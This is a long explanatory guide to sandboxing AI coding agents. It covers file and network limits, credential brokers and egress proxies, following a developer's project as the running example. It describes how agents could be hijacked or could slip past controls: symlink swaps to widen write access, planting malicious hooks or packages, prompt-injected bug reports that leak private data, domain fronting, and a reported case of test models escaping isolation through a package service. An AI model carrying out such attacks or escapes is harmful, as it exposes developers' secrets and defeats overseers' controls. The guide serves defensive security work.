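A private home directory avoids some of these repairs. The runner puts an empty directory where the command expects the user's home, so tools can create settings and caches there as usual. Adding `--tmpfs /home/ana` to the bubblewrap command for Ana's tests, just before the line that makes the project writable, would do this.

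Hazmat, an open-source tool, runs the agent under a separate user account with its own home directory and shares only the project with it. The operating system's ordinary checks stop the agent from reading the developer's keys. Help Net Security's *Hazmat* describes a demonstration in which one command writes a file into a test project but fails to read a private key from the developer's home directory.

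Before each session, Hazmat prints what the agent can read and write. In an example from its documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Hazmat* (2026), the agent can write to the project and read the folder of downloaded Go libraries. Hazmat found and added that folder automatically, which spares users some of makandra's work. The documentation also warns that the agent shares `/tmp` with other programs and can read their temporary files. Hazmat's developers call its design verified, but Help Net Security notes that they checked a formal model of the design, and the program itself can still have bugs.

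A separate account for the agent keeps the user's files private only if it can't read the user's home directory, and Codex's accounts on Windows can read it. On a Mac, separate accounts also interfere with programs that open windows. Code of Honor's *Sandboxing all the way down* explains that macOS ties windows to the logged-in user, so a phone simulator or a test browser won't run normally under the agent's account.

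The strictest designs run the agent's commands on a machine that contains only the project. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that run commands in a small Linux system. The user chooses which folders the system contains and whether each is read-only. The agent itself runs outside the system, so it can't accidentally modify its own program.

Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork because its users often can't judge a shell command. The only host files in the machine are those in the folder the user selected and the `.claude` folder. Users can make a folder read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. Blocking deletion would have prevented several of the accidents described earlier, although the agent could presumably still overwrite files.

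Someone has to set up the project's tools again on a separate machine, as with a cloud runner. OpenAI adds that some tasks depend on tools that run on the host.

### Which file limits NVIDIA calls mandatory

NVIDIA divides its advice into mandatory and recommended controls. For files, it makes two mandatory:

- Block writes outside the workspace.
- Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are.

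Blocking reads outside the workspace is only recommended.

Writing calls for stricter limits than reading because a changed file can become a running program. A terminal runs `~/.zshrc` each time it opens. A fake `python` placed in `~/.local/bin` may run whenever the developer types that name. An altered `~/.gitconfig` can redirect data to an attacker's address. Stolen data is useful to an attacker only once it leaves the machine, and NVIDIA also makes network limits mandatory. An operator who allows wide network access should therefore treat the limit on reading as mandatory too.

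NVIDIA also distinguishes between limits that a person may waive and limits that nobody may waive during a session. Commands can write freely in the workspace, except to configuration files. A rule may allow access to an exact path for a known need, such as `~/.ssh/gitlab-key`. Most other requests need approval each time. The agent should never change its own configuration files, even with approval, and the user has to edit them by hand.

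Approving an extra path is riskier than it looks, because the path can be made to lead somewhere else after it is approved. Zed, the maker of a code editor, describes an attack that uses a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. Suppose a hostile agent can write to `/home/ana/shop` and asks for write access to `/home/ana/shop/build`. Ana agrees, since the folder is inside her project. Before the sandbox starts, a second command replaces `build` with a link to `/home/ana`. The sandbox then makes her whole home directory writable, and the agent can add its own key to the list of keys allowed to log in. The window for the swap usually lasts a few hundred microseconds, but the agent can try repeatedly. Zed detects the swap and refuses to run the command.

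### Files that other programs act on later

Some files inside the workspace need protection for the same reason as `~/.zshrc`. A Git hook, for example, is a script that Git runs automatically at a certain point, such as just before it records a commit. If an agent writes a hook, the sandbox limits only the command that writes it. The hook runs later with all of Ana's rights, when she commits from her own terminal.

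Agent settings carry the same risk. They can include commands that the harness runs when a session starts, often outside the sandbox. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a settings file with such a command, and Claude Code ran it before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the answer before it reads the project's settings.

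Products differ in how much they lock. The table draws on documentation from OpenAI, Zed, Anthropic and Cursor, and on Docker's *Workspace trust*.

| Product | What sandboxed commands can't change in the workspace |
| --- | --- |
| Codex | Everything in `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` |
| Zed | All Git data, even if the user has approved writing everywhere else |
| Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime | `.git/hooks`, `.git/config`, `.mcp.json`, two folders in `.claude`, and shell startup files |
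| Cursor on macOS | `.git/hooks`, `.git/config`, `.vscode`, most of `.cursor`, and a few other settings files |
| Docker's virtual machine | Nothing, if the project is shared directly |

Of the five products, Docker's isolates the running command most strongly, but it still lets the agent change the hooks. A virtual machine doesn't protect against a file that reaches the host and is run there by another program.

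Locking all of `.git` also prevents the agent from committing its work, because each commit adds data there. The narrower rules from Anthropic and Cursor allow commits while still protecting the hooks. makandra instead exempts Git commands from the sandbox so that agents can merge and reorganise commits. This gives up more protection, because Git can start other programs.

### Packages, build scripts and review

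A runner can't lock every file that might run later, because writing such files is the agent's job. Zed gives the example of a `Makefile`, a list of build steps. If the agent adds a harmful step, that step runs when the developer next types `make` in an ordinary terminal. A `build.rs` file in a Rust project can carry the same risk, as can a test or any other source file.

Changes to installed packages are harder to notice. OpenAI describes an agent that plants malicious code in `node_modules/prettier`, the project's copy of a code formatter. Many editors run Prettier whenever the user saves a file, which could run the malicious code outside the sandbox. The change might not appear in `git status`, because projects usually tell Git to ignore `node_modules`.

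Docker advises users to review the agent's changes as they would those of an untrusted contributor. This works for files that Git tracks. A new line in a `Makefile` or in the scripts of `package.json` shows up in the diff, the list of changed lines, where a careful reader can question it. The diff leaves out ignored files, such as installed packages. It also leaves out Git hooks, which Docker Workshop tells users to check separately. Submodules, which are Git projects inside the main one, are another gap. Zed warns that an agent can create one with its own Git settings, which can name a program for Git to run.

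Malicious code can also run before anyone reviews the diff. In Rust projects, for example, the editor's helper program `rust-analyzer` builds and runs certain code, called procedural macros, to analyse the project.

Replacing packages is more reliable than reading them. `npm ci` deletes `node_modules` and downloads the versions listed in the project's lock file. Ana then has to review only the lock file, which Git tracks, but she still has to trust the packages' publishers.

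### A policy for a small web project

The policy below applies these choices to Ana's shop in `/home/ana/shop`. She works on Linux, has installed Node in `~/.nvm`, and uses an editor that reads `.vscode`. Paths without a leading `/` or `~` are inside the project.

| Path | Right | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `/usr`, `/lib`, `/etc` and similar | Read | The shell, Git and other tools need them |
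| `~/.nvm` | Read | `npm test` needs Node |
| The rest of `/home/ana` | None; an empty temporary directory takes its place | It holds keys, personal files and other projects |
| `/tmp` | Write, in a private copy | Test tools store temporary files there |
| The project, apart from the paths below | Write | The agent has to edit source, tests and build files |
| `.env`, `.env.old` | None | They hold credentials for the live shop |
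| `node_modules` | Read | The tests need the packages, but Ana's editor also runs code from here |
| `.git` | Read | The history is useful, but Git runs hooks from here with Ana's rights |
| `.claude`, `.mcp.json`, `CLAUDE.md` | Read | They control what the agent does and starts in later sessions |
| `.vscode` | Read | The editor can start tasks that this folder defines |

The runner also has to stop the agent from creating any protected path that doesn't exist yet. A new `.vscode/tasks.json` is as dangerous as an altered one. The agent now runs four commands:

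| Command | Result | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `sed -i 's/expires_at/expiresAt/' src/auth.ts` | Succeeds | The source file is in the writable part of the project |
| `npm test` | Succeeds | The command can read Node and the packages, and can write its report |
| `npm install zod` | Fails | `node_modules` is read-only |
| `echo 'sh sync.sh' >> .git/hooks/pre-commit` | Fails | `.git` is read-only |

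The second result depends on the tests using made-up credentials. Tests that need the real ones in `.env` will fail, and Ana should give them a separate file of test values.

The failed installation is the main inconvenience. Ana could run it in her own terminal, but packages can include installation scripts, which would run with all her permissions. Hazmat's documentation cites a 2026 attack through the popular package axios, whose script installed remote-control software within two seconds. It is safer to install packages in a separate step, in a sandbox that can write to `node_modules` and reach the package site, with installation scripts turned off. Hazmat turns them off by default, although some packages need them to work. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex also installs packages in a separate step before the agent starts, then turns the network off by default.

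Under this policy, Ana has to make the commits herself, which is a good time to read the diff. Until she has read it, she should run the tests only through the sandbox, because the agent can edit both the tests and the `test` script in `package.json`. Running `npm test` in an ordinary terminal would give that unreviewed code access to her whole account.

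## How can an agent use an account without holding its password or key?

An agent can use an account through a credential broker, a program outside the sandbox that holds the secret and adds it to approved requests. The agent then has no key to leak, although it can still misuse the account in any way the broker allows. A simpler and very common arrangement gives the agent a long-lived key in an environment variable or a file, where every program the agent starts can read it.

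### A key in the environment

Suppose Ana wants her agent to push its fix for auth.ts to GitHub. The quickest way is to put an access token in the environment variable `GITHUB_TOKEN` before she starts the agent. Any package that `npm test` loads can then read the token, even though the tests don't use GitHub.

A token like this works for anyone who has a copy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the service receiving it can't distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. Keeping the token in a secrets manager doesn't help if the runner copies it into the environment, because the agent's code can read it there, as OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns.

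A model can also leak a key by accident. Docker describes an agent that reads `.env` only to find a key's name. The live key is then in the model's context and can end up in a test file or a commit. Docker cites a report by the security company GitGuardian, which counted about 28.65 million new secrets pushed to public GitHub repositories in 2025. AI-assisted code leaked secrets at about twice the general rate, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference the AI caused.

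Attackers look for the keys that agents hold. The agent OpenClaw kept all of its keys in one plaintext file that every add-on could read. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* reports that researchers found 341 malicious add-ons in its registry, a count that later passed 800, and that the file was their main target. An attacker may not need malicious code. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that someone found an exposed agent dashboard at the research organisation METR and prompted the agent to reveal its key. The attacker used the key for about three weeks and consumed roughly $600,000 of model credits.

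People still hard-code credentials into agents because it is easy. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), Itamar Apelblat of Token Security says that 51% of the external actions his company found in chatbots relied on hard-coded credentials. He says that a fixed key is the fastest way to get a demonstration working, and that the business users who set up many of these chatbots often know no other method. The same research found that 65.4% of the chatbots had never been used but still had live access.

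### From removing the key to using a broker

The table compares the usual practice with the alternatives, from the simplest to the strongest that still lets the agent use the account.

| Arrangement | What a command in the sandbox can read | What a thief can do with a copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-lived key in a variable or file | The key | Everything the key allows, until someone revokes it |
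| No key in the environment | Nothing | Nothing, but the agent can't use the account either |
| Short-lived, narrow token | The token | A few kinds of action, until the token expires |
| Identity token exchanged for a temporary one | Both tokens | Act briefly as the agent, unless the tokens work only from its machine |
| Credential broker | A placeholder, or a credential for the broker | Nothing at the real service |

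Removing keys is enough for tasks that need no account, such as fixing the tests in auth.ts. Bubblewrap passes on Ana's environment variables by default, but adding `--unsetenv GITHUB_TOKEN` to her command removes the token. Claude Code's `sandbox.credentials` setting blocks sandboxed commands from reading secret variables and credential files.

If the agent does need GitHub, Ana could give it a token that covers one repository and expires after an hour. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* that the expiry gives little protection if a refresh token is stored beside it. A refresh token can obtain new short-lived tokens, so a thief who copies it can keep renewing access.

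According to *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic did not rely on narrow tokens in its hosted agent service because whoever sets a token's limits has to guess what the model can't do with it, and the guess can go out of date as models improve. In an earlier design of the service, an attacker who got the tokens could have used them to start new, unrestricted sessions.

An identity token lets the sandbox start without a key to the service. The platform that runs the sandbox issues this token, a signed statement of which job is running, and the sandbox exchanges it for a temporary access token. The platform can invalidate the identity token once the job ends. An identity token also replaces the secret that a program normally needs to log in to the store holding its other secrets. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how HashiCorp Vault, one such store, now accepts an identity document instead.

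*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) ties each temporary token to the identity of the agent that received it, so no other program can use a copy, though a hijacked agent can still use its own token.

A credential broker keeps even the temporary token out of the sandbox. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, places one beside each agent. To call Anthropic's API, the interface programs use to access its models, the agent sends a request without a key to a local address. The broker adds the key, forwards the request and returns the response, so the agent's container holds no keys. An audit had previously found the agents' keys in shell startup files, `.env` files and settings that any user could read.

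Thakker recommends combining these methods. The broker verifies the agent's identity, obtains a short-lived credential for a single call, and attaches it to the outgoing request. The agent still usually needs something to identify itself with. In OpenAI's design, the agent's code can read one key, but that key only permits connecting a sandbox to the service.

### How one Git push reaches GitHub

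Anthropic built a broker for GitHub into its cloud version of Claude Code. Suppose Ana starts a cloud session and the agent commits its fix to a branch called `fix-auth`, a separate line of changes that she can review before merging it into the main version. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) and Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describe what happens next:

1. The agent requests `git push origin fix-auth`, and the runner executes it in the session's virtual machine.
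2. Git connects to Anthropic's proxy instead of GitHub. It identifies itself with a scoped credential that Anthropic created for this proxy.
3. The proxy verifies the credential and checks the repository and the branch. A push may go only to the session's current working branch.
4. The proxy replaces the scoped credential with Ana's real GitHub token and forwards the push.
5. GitHub receives an ordinary push with a valid token and adds the commits to `fix-auth`.

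If a hijacked agent tries `git push origin main`, the proxy rejects the push at step 3, before it attaches the real token. The token stays encrypted on Anthropic's servers, so no command in the virtual machine can print it.

The proxy also handles requests to GitHub's API, which programs use to read issues or open pull requests (proposals to merge a branch). These requests can reach only the repositories that Ana has attached to the session. In the commands the agent runs, `GITHUB_TOKEN` is set to the placeholder `proxy-injected`, and the proxy substitutes the real token in outgoing requests. Ana loses this protection if she adds her own token to the environment's settings, because Anthropic passes that token into the virtual machine unchanged.

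Anthropic's hosted agent service handles Git differently. It uses the repository's token to copy the project during setup, then configures the local Git remote (the saved address that Git pushes to) with the token so that the agent can push without handling it. But Git normally stores that address in a readable file, so this arrangement is weaker than the proxy unless something else keeps commands from reading the token.

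### Cloudflare's rules for sites and Nono's rules for tools

A general broker needs a way to decide which requests get a secret. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a system where the operator writes a short function for each site. When code in the sandbox contacts that site, the function runs outside the sandbox and can add a key to the request, change the request or refuse it. It can also look up a different key for each sandbox, so two customers' agents never share one.

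Cloudflare's simplest example adds the secret to every request for a given site, so a command that reads an issue and one that deletes a repository would both get the secret. The operator can write code to treat these requests differently, and another of Cloudflare's examples allows only plain reads.

Nono, an open-source sandbox for the developer's own machine, can also set permissions for each tool by starting it in its own sandbox, rather than giving the whole session one set of permissions. The tool receives a stand-in credential that expires when the call finishes, which Help Net Security's *Nono* calls a phantom credential. A proxy outside the sandbox fetches the real key from a store such as the operating system's keychain and adds it only to the approved request.

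An example policy in nolabs' *nono* allows GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, to list and view issues. The proxy separately limits the token to read requests for one repository's issues, so if a flaw in `gh` made it attempt something else, the proxy would still block it. The policy can also let Git start `ssh` while preventing the agent from starting it directly. Such policies give much finer control than a rule for a whole site, but someone has to write and maintain one for every tool.

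### The confused deputy

A broker hides the key from the agent, but the agent can still use the access that the key gives. Security researchers call the resulting problem the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own rights on behalf of a requester who has fewer.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the original example. A compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory, which also held the billing file. A user who had no right to change the billing file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler did have that right, so it overwrote the bills.

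An agent can be tricked in the same way. Thakker calls a proxy that adds credentials to any request "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". Suppose Ana attaches two repositories to one session, her public shop and a private one with her suppliers' prices. A stranger files a bug report in the public repository that also asks for the price list to be posted in a comment. The stranger can't read the private repository, but the agent can. If the model follows the request, the broker receives a valid comment from the right session and attaches Ana's token.

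### Separate identities for agents

One option is to give each agent its own identity and rights. Thakker distinguishes an agent that works for the business from one that does a task for a person. An agent that sorts support tickets for the business uses only its own identity, and can read the queue but change only labels and routing. When an agent works for an engineer, each request carries both the agent's identity and the engineer's. The agent can do only what both it and the engineer are allowed to do, and the logs show both names.

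Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions* describes a limit of this kind for the company's cloud coding agent. When the agent works on a user's behalf, its access is limited to the narrower of the user's own permissions and those the user has granted to Mistral's app. If Ana's agent had no right to the private repository, the stranger's request would fail, even though Ana can read the prices herself.

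That doesn't help when the task needs both repositories. An identity shows which agent sent a request but not whether Ana or a stranger prompted it. Even a token that proves its holder has the right key can't prove that the model chose the action for an authorised purpose. Rashidi's survey found only two papers on how coding agents get credentials and pass them on. One showed formally that a single unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification of every agent after it.

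### Limits on operations and destinations

A broker can also restrict what each request does. In NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox, a read-only policy lets an agent fetch data from GitHub but blocks an attempt to write a file called `hello_world.py`. The log records the operation, the path and the rule that blocked it. Such a policy would stop Ana's agent from posting anything, including the price list.

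*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) also checks the structure of the request. Its broker checks that the policy allows the operation, site and path, and then that the content has the expected fields. For SSH, the broker runs the remote command itself, but only if the command matches an approved template and the server proves that it holds the expected key. Docker's sandbox lets commands use the developer's SSH keys through the host, but doesn't limit what they do after logging in.

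These checks can't prevent a leak when the agent is supposed to write to a place that outsiders can read. A comment with Ana's price list has the same fields as a comment about a bug. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that permission checks which ignore the content and quantity of data can't prevent leaks to an allowed destination that outsiders can read. Such checks therefore have to work alongside a check on the content.

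Content checks have trouble catching slow leaks. Thakker suggests that companies rehearse an attack in which a support agent reads a ticket with hidden instructions and then adds a few other customers' records to each reply to the attacker. Each reply goes to an allowed recipient through the normal channel.

### Proposing a change without applying it

The agent can also be allowed to propose changes but not apply them. Thakker would let a coding agent commit to its own branch and open a pull request, but not merge it, push to protected branches or overwrite their history. GitHub or a similar service should enforce these rules, so that they hold even if the agent gets around its own policy. For infrastructure, the agent can prepare a change and show what it would do before the change goes through the same review as a person's.

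*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a stronger form of approval, in which a person signs a statement of what the agent may do and approves individual actions, from another device if necessary. Hardware holds the agent's keys, with a separate key for each service, and a record links every action to the person who authorised it.

The reviewer still has to notice the problem, which approval fatigue makes less likely. Some proposals also do harm before anyone reviews them. If the agent pushes private data to a branch of a public repository, anyone can read it immediately. A push can also start automated jobs on the company's servers, and those jobs may have their own secrets. An operator who relies on review has to check what a push or pull request triggers automatically.

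### What a broker costs

Many services don't accept identity tokens, so a platform that wants to use them has to build its own exchange. For a service that takes only a fixed key, Thakker considers a broker the only way to keep the key out of the agent's hands. The key is still long-lived, and someone has to replace it from time to time.

Brokers don't handle every kind of connection. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that its proxy inserts secrets into the headers (the lines before the content) of encrypted web requests, but not into the content or into unencrypted requests. A program that logs in to a database through the database's own protocol would need another solution. So would a tool that uses its key to calculate a signature, because a placeholder would produce the wrong signature.

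The proxy also has to decrypt a request before it can insert anything, and some tools don't allow that. According to the open-source sandbox devsandbox, some cloud development kits and security programs fail behind its proxy because they accept only particular certificates. nono has a separate mode in which the proxy leaves encryption intact and checks only the destination.

Some tools are built to use a real credential stored on the machine. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, `gh` works with a placeholder credential, but a script that needs the actual value of `GITHUB_TOKEN` doesn't. Amazon's browser-based sign-in doesn't work there either. Some agents check the format of a key at startup, so Docker lets users choose a placeholder that passes the check. For tools that store sign-in details in a local file, Docker supports JSON but not TOML, another common format.

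A service can also send the secret back, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. Docker searches responses for custom secrets, including several encoded forms of them, and masks any it finds. It can miss a secret that the service has split across fields, and masking can make a response unreadable to the program that requested it.

If the broker stops, so does every task that needs one of its accounts. A missing approval can also stop a task in an unattended run. When nobody is there to approve a credential's use, Docker starts the sandbox without the credential and prints a warning if it was required. The agent may then work for some time before it reaches the step that needs the account.

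An attacker who takes over the broker gets every key it holds. Jin and colleagues call the broker "a high-value target", and their guarantees depend on the attacker having no administrator rights on the machine. They suggest moving the broker's most sensitive parts into a protected area of the processor. Thakker adds that putting a secret store on the same host as the agent only moves the secret.

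Even a well-isolated broker may depend on files that the agent can change. Docker's proxy can run a helper program on the host to fetch a key. A helper in the project folder would be as risky as a writable Git hook, so Docker tells users to keep helpers, and everything they load, out of any folder the sandbox can write to.

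## Which network connections should an agent be allowed to make?

An agent should be able to reach only the sites its current task needs. Many coding tasks need none once their packages are installed. For example, the tests in auth.ts run without a connection. Adding a package to Ana's shop requires a connection, which is harder to permit safely because a site that sends packages to her agent can often receive data from it too.

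### Why file limits and network limits depend on each other

Anthropic argues that file limits and network limits don't work without each other. If Ana leaves the network open, a hijacked agent can send out anything it can read. That includes her SSH keys by default, and the shop's source code even under the strictest file policy. If she restricts the network but lets commands write anywhere, the agent can add a line to `~/.zshrc` that runs outside the sandbox, with an unrestricted connection, the next time she opens a terminal.

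Claude Code has a setting that turns off the file limits but keeps the network limits. Anthropic warns that with it on, a command can rewrite Claude Code's settings to widen its access on the next run. For this reason, a downloaded project can't turn the setting on.

By default, OpenAI relies on blocking network access to keep Codex from uploading the secrets it can read. A developer who turns on network access for one download therefore exposes those secrets, even if the file rules stay the same.

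### How a connection leaves the sandbox

Suppose Ana's agent runs `npm view zod`, which looks up a package in npm's public registry. From Anthropic's description of Claude Code, the request takes this route through the egress proxy on Linux:

1. The command starts in its own network namespace, which has no link to Ana's network.
2. Environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` direct npm to the proxy. The request leaves the sandbox through a local socket.
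3. npm asks the proxy for a connection to `registry.npmjs.org`, and the proxy looks for that name in its lists of allowed and denied domains.
4. If the name is on the allowed list, the request continues. If it is on the denied list, the proxy refuses. If it is on neither, the command waits while Ana decides.
5. The proxy looks up the site's numeric address, checks that it isn't a local one, and opens the connection.

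The last check exists because a domain's owner chooses which address its name leads to. An approved name could lead to a database on Ana's own machine or, on a rented server, to the internal address where cloud providers hand out the server's credentials. Codex makes a similar check and by default also blocks addresses on private networks. OpenAI acknowledges that an address can still change between the check and the connection, and recommends adding a lower-level control if attackers might try this.

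On macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. On Windows, Codex relies on its separate accounts and the firewall.

Some programs, including plain `ssh` and most database drivers, ignore the proxy variables and try to connect directly, so they fail even if the site is on the allowed list. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer's tests couldn't reach an outside service even though internet access was on. Another user explained that requests from Node have to use the proxy variable. A "Network is unreachable" error suggests that the program never contacted the proxy, while a 403 error usually means that the proxy refused the site.

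### What the proxy can see of encrypted traffic

Most web traffic is encrypted between the program and the site. By default, Claude Code's proxy receives the site's name and port, then relays the encrypted data in both directions. It can't read which page the program requested or what data the program sent. `npm install`, which downloads a package, and `npm publish`, which uploads one, both connect to `registry.npmjs.org`, so the proxy can't distinguish them.

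The proxy also has to rely on the program to give the site's real name. Large hosting companies serve many unrelated sites from the same addresses, so a program can give the proxy the name of an approved site and then, inside the encrypted connection, request a different site at the same company. Both Anthropic and Docker warn that this technique, called domain fronting, may bypass their filters.

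A proxy can close this gap by decrypting the traffic. It presents its own certificate in place of the site's, reads the request, and encrypts it again for the real site. Programs accept only certificates from an authority they trust, so the runner has to add the proxy's certificate authority to those trusted in the sandbox. In Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), each sandbox gets its own temporary authority, whose private key stays outside the sandbox.

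Once the proxy can read requests, an operator can write more precise rules:

- By operation: *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) describes a limited mode that allows only operations meant for reading, such as GET. This would block `npm publish`, which sends its package with a PUT request.
- By path: the firewall for GitHub's cloud agent, Copilot, can allow `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` without allowing the rest of that site.
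- By content: Help Net Security's *Pipelock* (2026) covers an open-source proxy that searches requests for 48 patterns of credentials and other sensitive numbers, including encoded copies. It also caps the amount of data for each domain and blocks anything it can't scan.

As with a credential broker, decryption breaks programs that accept only the site's own certificate, and it exposes private data to the proxy in readable form. A proxy that decrypts traffic doesn't necessarily filter it. Claude Code's experimental decryption option is meant for inserting credentials, and Anthropic says it adds no content filtering.

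### No network, a fixed list, questions or open access

| Policy | Example | What a hijacked agent can reach | Cost to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No network | Codex on a developer's machine, by default | Nothing outside the sandbox | Downloads and tests against real services fail |
| Fixed allowlist | GitLab's flows | Any service on the list | Somebody has to find the right sites and maintain the list |
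| Ask about new domains | Claude Code's sandbox in manual mode | Listed sites and any that a person approves | Interruptions, and approval fatigue |
| Open access | Codex with the network on and its proxy off | Everything the machine can reach | None, until something goes wrong |

A Codex user can end up with the configuration in the last row by accident, because the network and the proxy have separate switches. Turning on only the network gives commands unrestricted access, while turning on only the proxy has no effect because the network stays off.

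OpenAI combines several of these policies for its own staff. Its settings, published in May 2026, allow connections to Microsoft's login site and OpenAI's own domains without approval, and require approval for unfamiliar domains. They always block `pastebin.com`, a text-sharing site, so nobody can approve an upload there in a hurry. Codex can log each connection that the proxy allows or refuses, and OpenAI uses these logs to see how often the sandbox blocks a connection or requests approval, and which rules need adjusting.

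GitLab always lets a sandboxed flow connect to the machine it runs on, the company's GitLab site and GitLab's workflow service. An administrator can also allow a recommended list of more than 100 domains for packages and development tools. This list is off by default, and GitLab warns that data could leak through those sites. Projects can allow additional sites in flexible mode, but can only block more sites in strict mode. GitLab reads a project's settings from its default branch, so an agent can't gain access by editing them on an unmerged branch.

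GitHub made the opposite choice for Copilot and turned the recommended list on by default so that the agent can download packages. GitHub accepts a higher risk of leaks in exchange for fewer failed tasks. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it, which gives a developer much of the information needed to correct the list.

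An agent may need only a short list of allowed domains. On Cursor's forum, one developer wrote that most of their projects needed only the npm registry and a couple of other services. Finding the exact names can still take what OpenAI's *Agent internet access* calls "some trial and error", partly because the same entry means different things in different products. An entry for `npmjs.org` also covers `registry.npmjs.org`, where npm gets its packages, in Copilot's firewall but not in Codex's local proxy. One of Cloudflare's examples seems to list the wrong name. It allows `github.com` and `npmjs.org` and compares names exactly, so its `npm install` command would normally be refused when it requests `registry.npmjs.org`.

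Setting an allowlist can also remove the defaults without warning. In Cursor, an administrator's allowlist replaces the built-in one, so a company that adds a single internal site must also copy in the package sites, or its agents can no longer install packages.

Asking about each new domain avoids the need for a complete list, but an approval often lasts longer than it is needed. If Ana chooses "Yes" in Claude Code, the site stays open for the rest of the session, so the agent can upload to a site she approved for a download. NVIDIA considers this kind of approval inadequate and recommends asking again for every connection that breaks the sandbox's rules, though asking that often would bring back approval fatigue.

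In Claude Code's auto mode, the model lists the sites a command needs, and a second model reviews the list together with the command. If the second model approves, the sites open for that command only. This keeps approvals from lasting too long, but a model now makes the decision. In the mode that skips permission checks, Claude Code allows unlisted sites without asking, unless someone has set a strict allowlist or blocked those sites by name.

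### Installing a package

Ana's agent decides that the shop needs zod, a package that checks the format of data, and runs `npm install zod`. If Ana puts the public registry on her allowlist, this install and later ones work immediately, but the agent can also install any other package in the registry, including a malicious one or the wrong one if it misspells a name. The registry also accepts uploads, so a hijacked agent using an attacker's npm account could publish Ana's source code as a package.

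Thakker told Help Net Security that many allowlists fail at package installation, because companies add the public registries to them. He recommends an internal mirror, a server that keeps the company's own copies of packages. The agent can reach the mirror but not the public registry. The company can hold back new releases for a while, which could keep out an attack like the one on axios if somebody discovers it in time. A person also has to approve each new dependency, so Ana's agent would have to wait for zod. Larger companies often run such a server already. For a developer working alone, setting one up may take more effort than it's worth.

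Another approach is to allow network access during setup and remove it before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes how the cloud version of Codex does this. A setup script runs with full internet access and any secrets it needs, such as a password for a private registry. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has allowed some access. Codex keeps the prepared container for up to 12 hours to avoid repeating the installation. When it reuses the container, it can run a second script to update packages that have changed since setup.

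This suits tasks whose packages are known in advance. If the agent finds halfway through that it needs zod, it can't install the package. Ana has to add it to the project or the setup script and start again. Changing the script also discards the prepared container. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer reported that none of their JavaScript projects had worked so far. Another replied that everything has to go into the setup script, because the connection closes afterwards.

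The setup phase also runs third-party code, including package installation scripts, while the network is open. In some products, these scripts have more access than the agent gets. GitLab runs its setup script before the sandbox starts, so the script can read the access token of whoever started the flow. GitLab therefore advises teams to have a security reviewer approve any change to the file that contains the script. Copilot's firewall doesn't cover setup steps either.

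Cloudflare's design is safer here because the installation runs inside the sandbox. The operator's program allows access to a few sites, runs `npm install`, and then blocks all web requests without restarting anything. If Ana corrected the site's name, this would give her a setup phase with a narrow allowlist. She could use the same sequence during a task if a program outside the agent's control opens and closes the network.

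An agent may also need to read zod's documentation, which it can do without a connection from the sandbox. By default, Codex's web search reads from an index of cached pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live ones. An attacker then can't change a page just before the agent reads it, and the site receives no request that could carry data. A cached page may be out of date, which matters most for a package released that week. OpenAI warns users to treat cached results as untrusted too, since a page may have contained hostile instructions when OpenAI indexed it.

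In Claude Code, permission to read a site can also allow commands to send data there. If Ana saves a rule that lets Claude fetch pages from the documentation site, Claude Code adds that site to the sandbox's allowlist, and every sandboxed command can then connect to the site.

### How data leaves through an approved site

OpenAI gives an example of an attack that an allowlist stops. A user asks Codex to fix a bug described on GitHub. The description includes a command that supposedly reproduces the bug but sends the project's latest commit to an outside site. If that site isn't on the allowlist, the connection fails. A rule that allows only read requests would also block it, because the command uses POST.

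The attacker can change the command to use a site on the list. Docker points out that allowing `github.com` allows everything on it, including what strangers have put there. The agent can download an attacker's instructions or code from it, and it can upload Ana's files to an attacker's repository if the instructions include a key for that repository. GitLab's recommended list contains `*.s3.amazonaws.com` and `storage.googleapis.com`, where any paying customer can rent storage.

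Allowing only read requests doesn't close this route, because a request's address can carry data. Everything after the question mark in a web address goes to the site, and an attacker who rents space there may be able to see it in a log. A proxy that decrypts traffic can look for keys in addresses, and Pipelock also checks for text that looks random, as encoded secrets often do. These checks will probably catch an agent that leaks a key by accident. They will do worse against an attacker who can try different encodings, or when the data is source code or a price list, which has no fixed pattern to search for. Thakker values inspection for showing what agents do, but doesn't expect network controls to solve this problem.

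An approved service may also have its own connections. A package mirror, for example, usually has to reach the public registries, so an agent that takes control of the mirror gains that access too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in internal security tests in July 2026 got past their isolation and reached the internet through a package service they were allowed to use. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their* (2026) concludes that an agent can affect systems beyond those on its network allowlist. It recommends that sensitive services check the identity and permissions behind each request, even one from a trusted development environment.

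The mirror is still better than an open registry in ordinary use, but it needs to be secured as carefully as the sandbox. Its operator should install security updates promptly, limit which sites the mirror can contact, and give agents an account that can only download.

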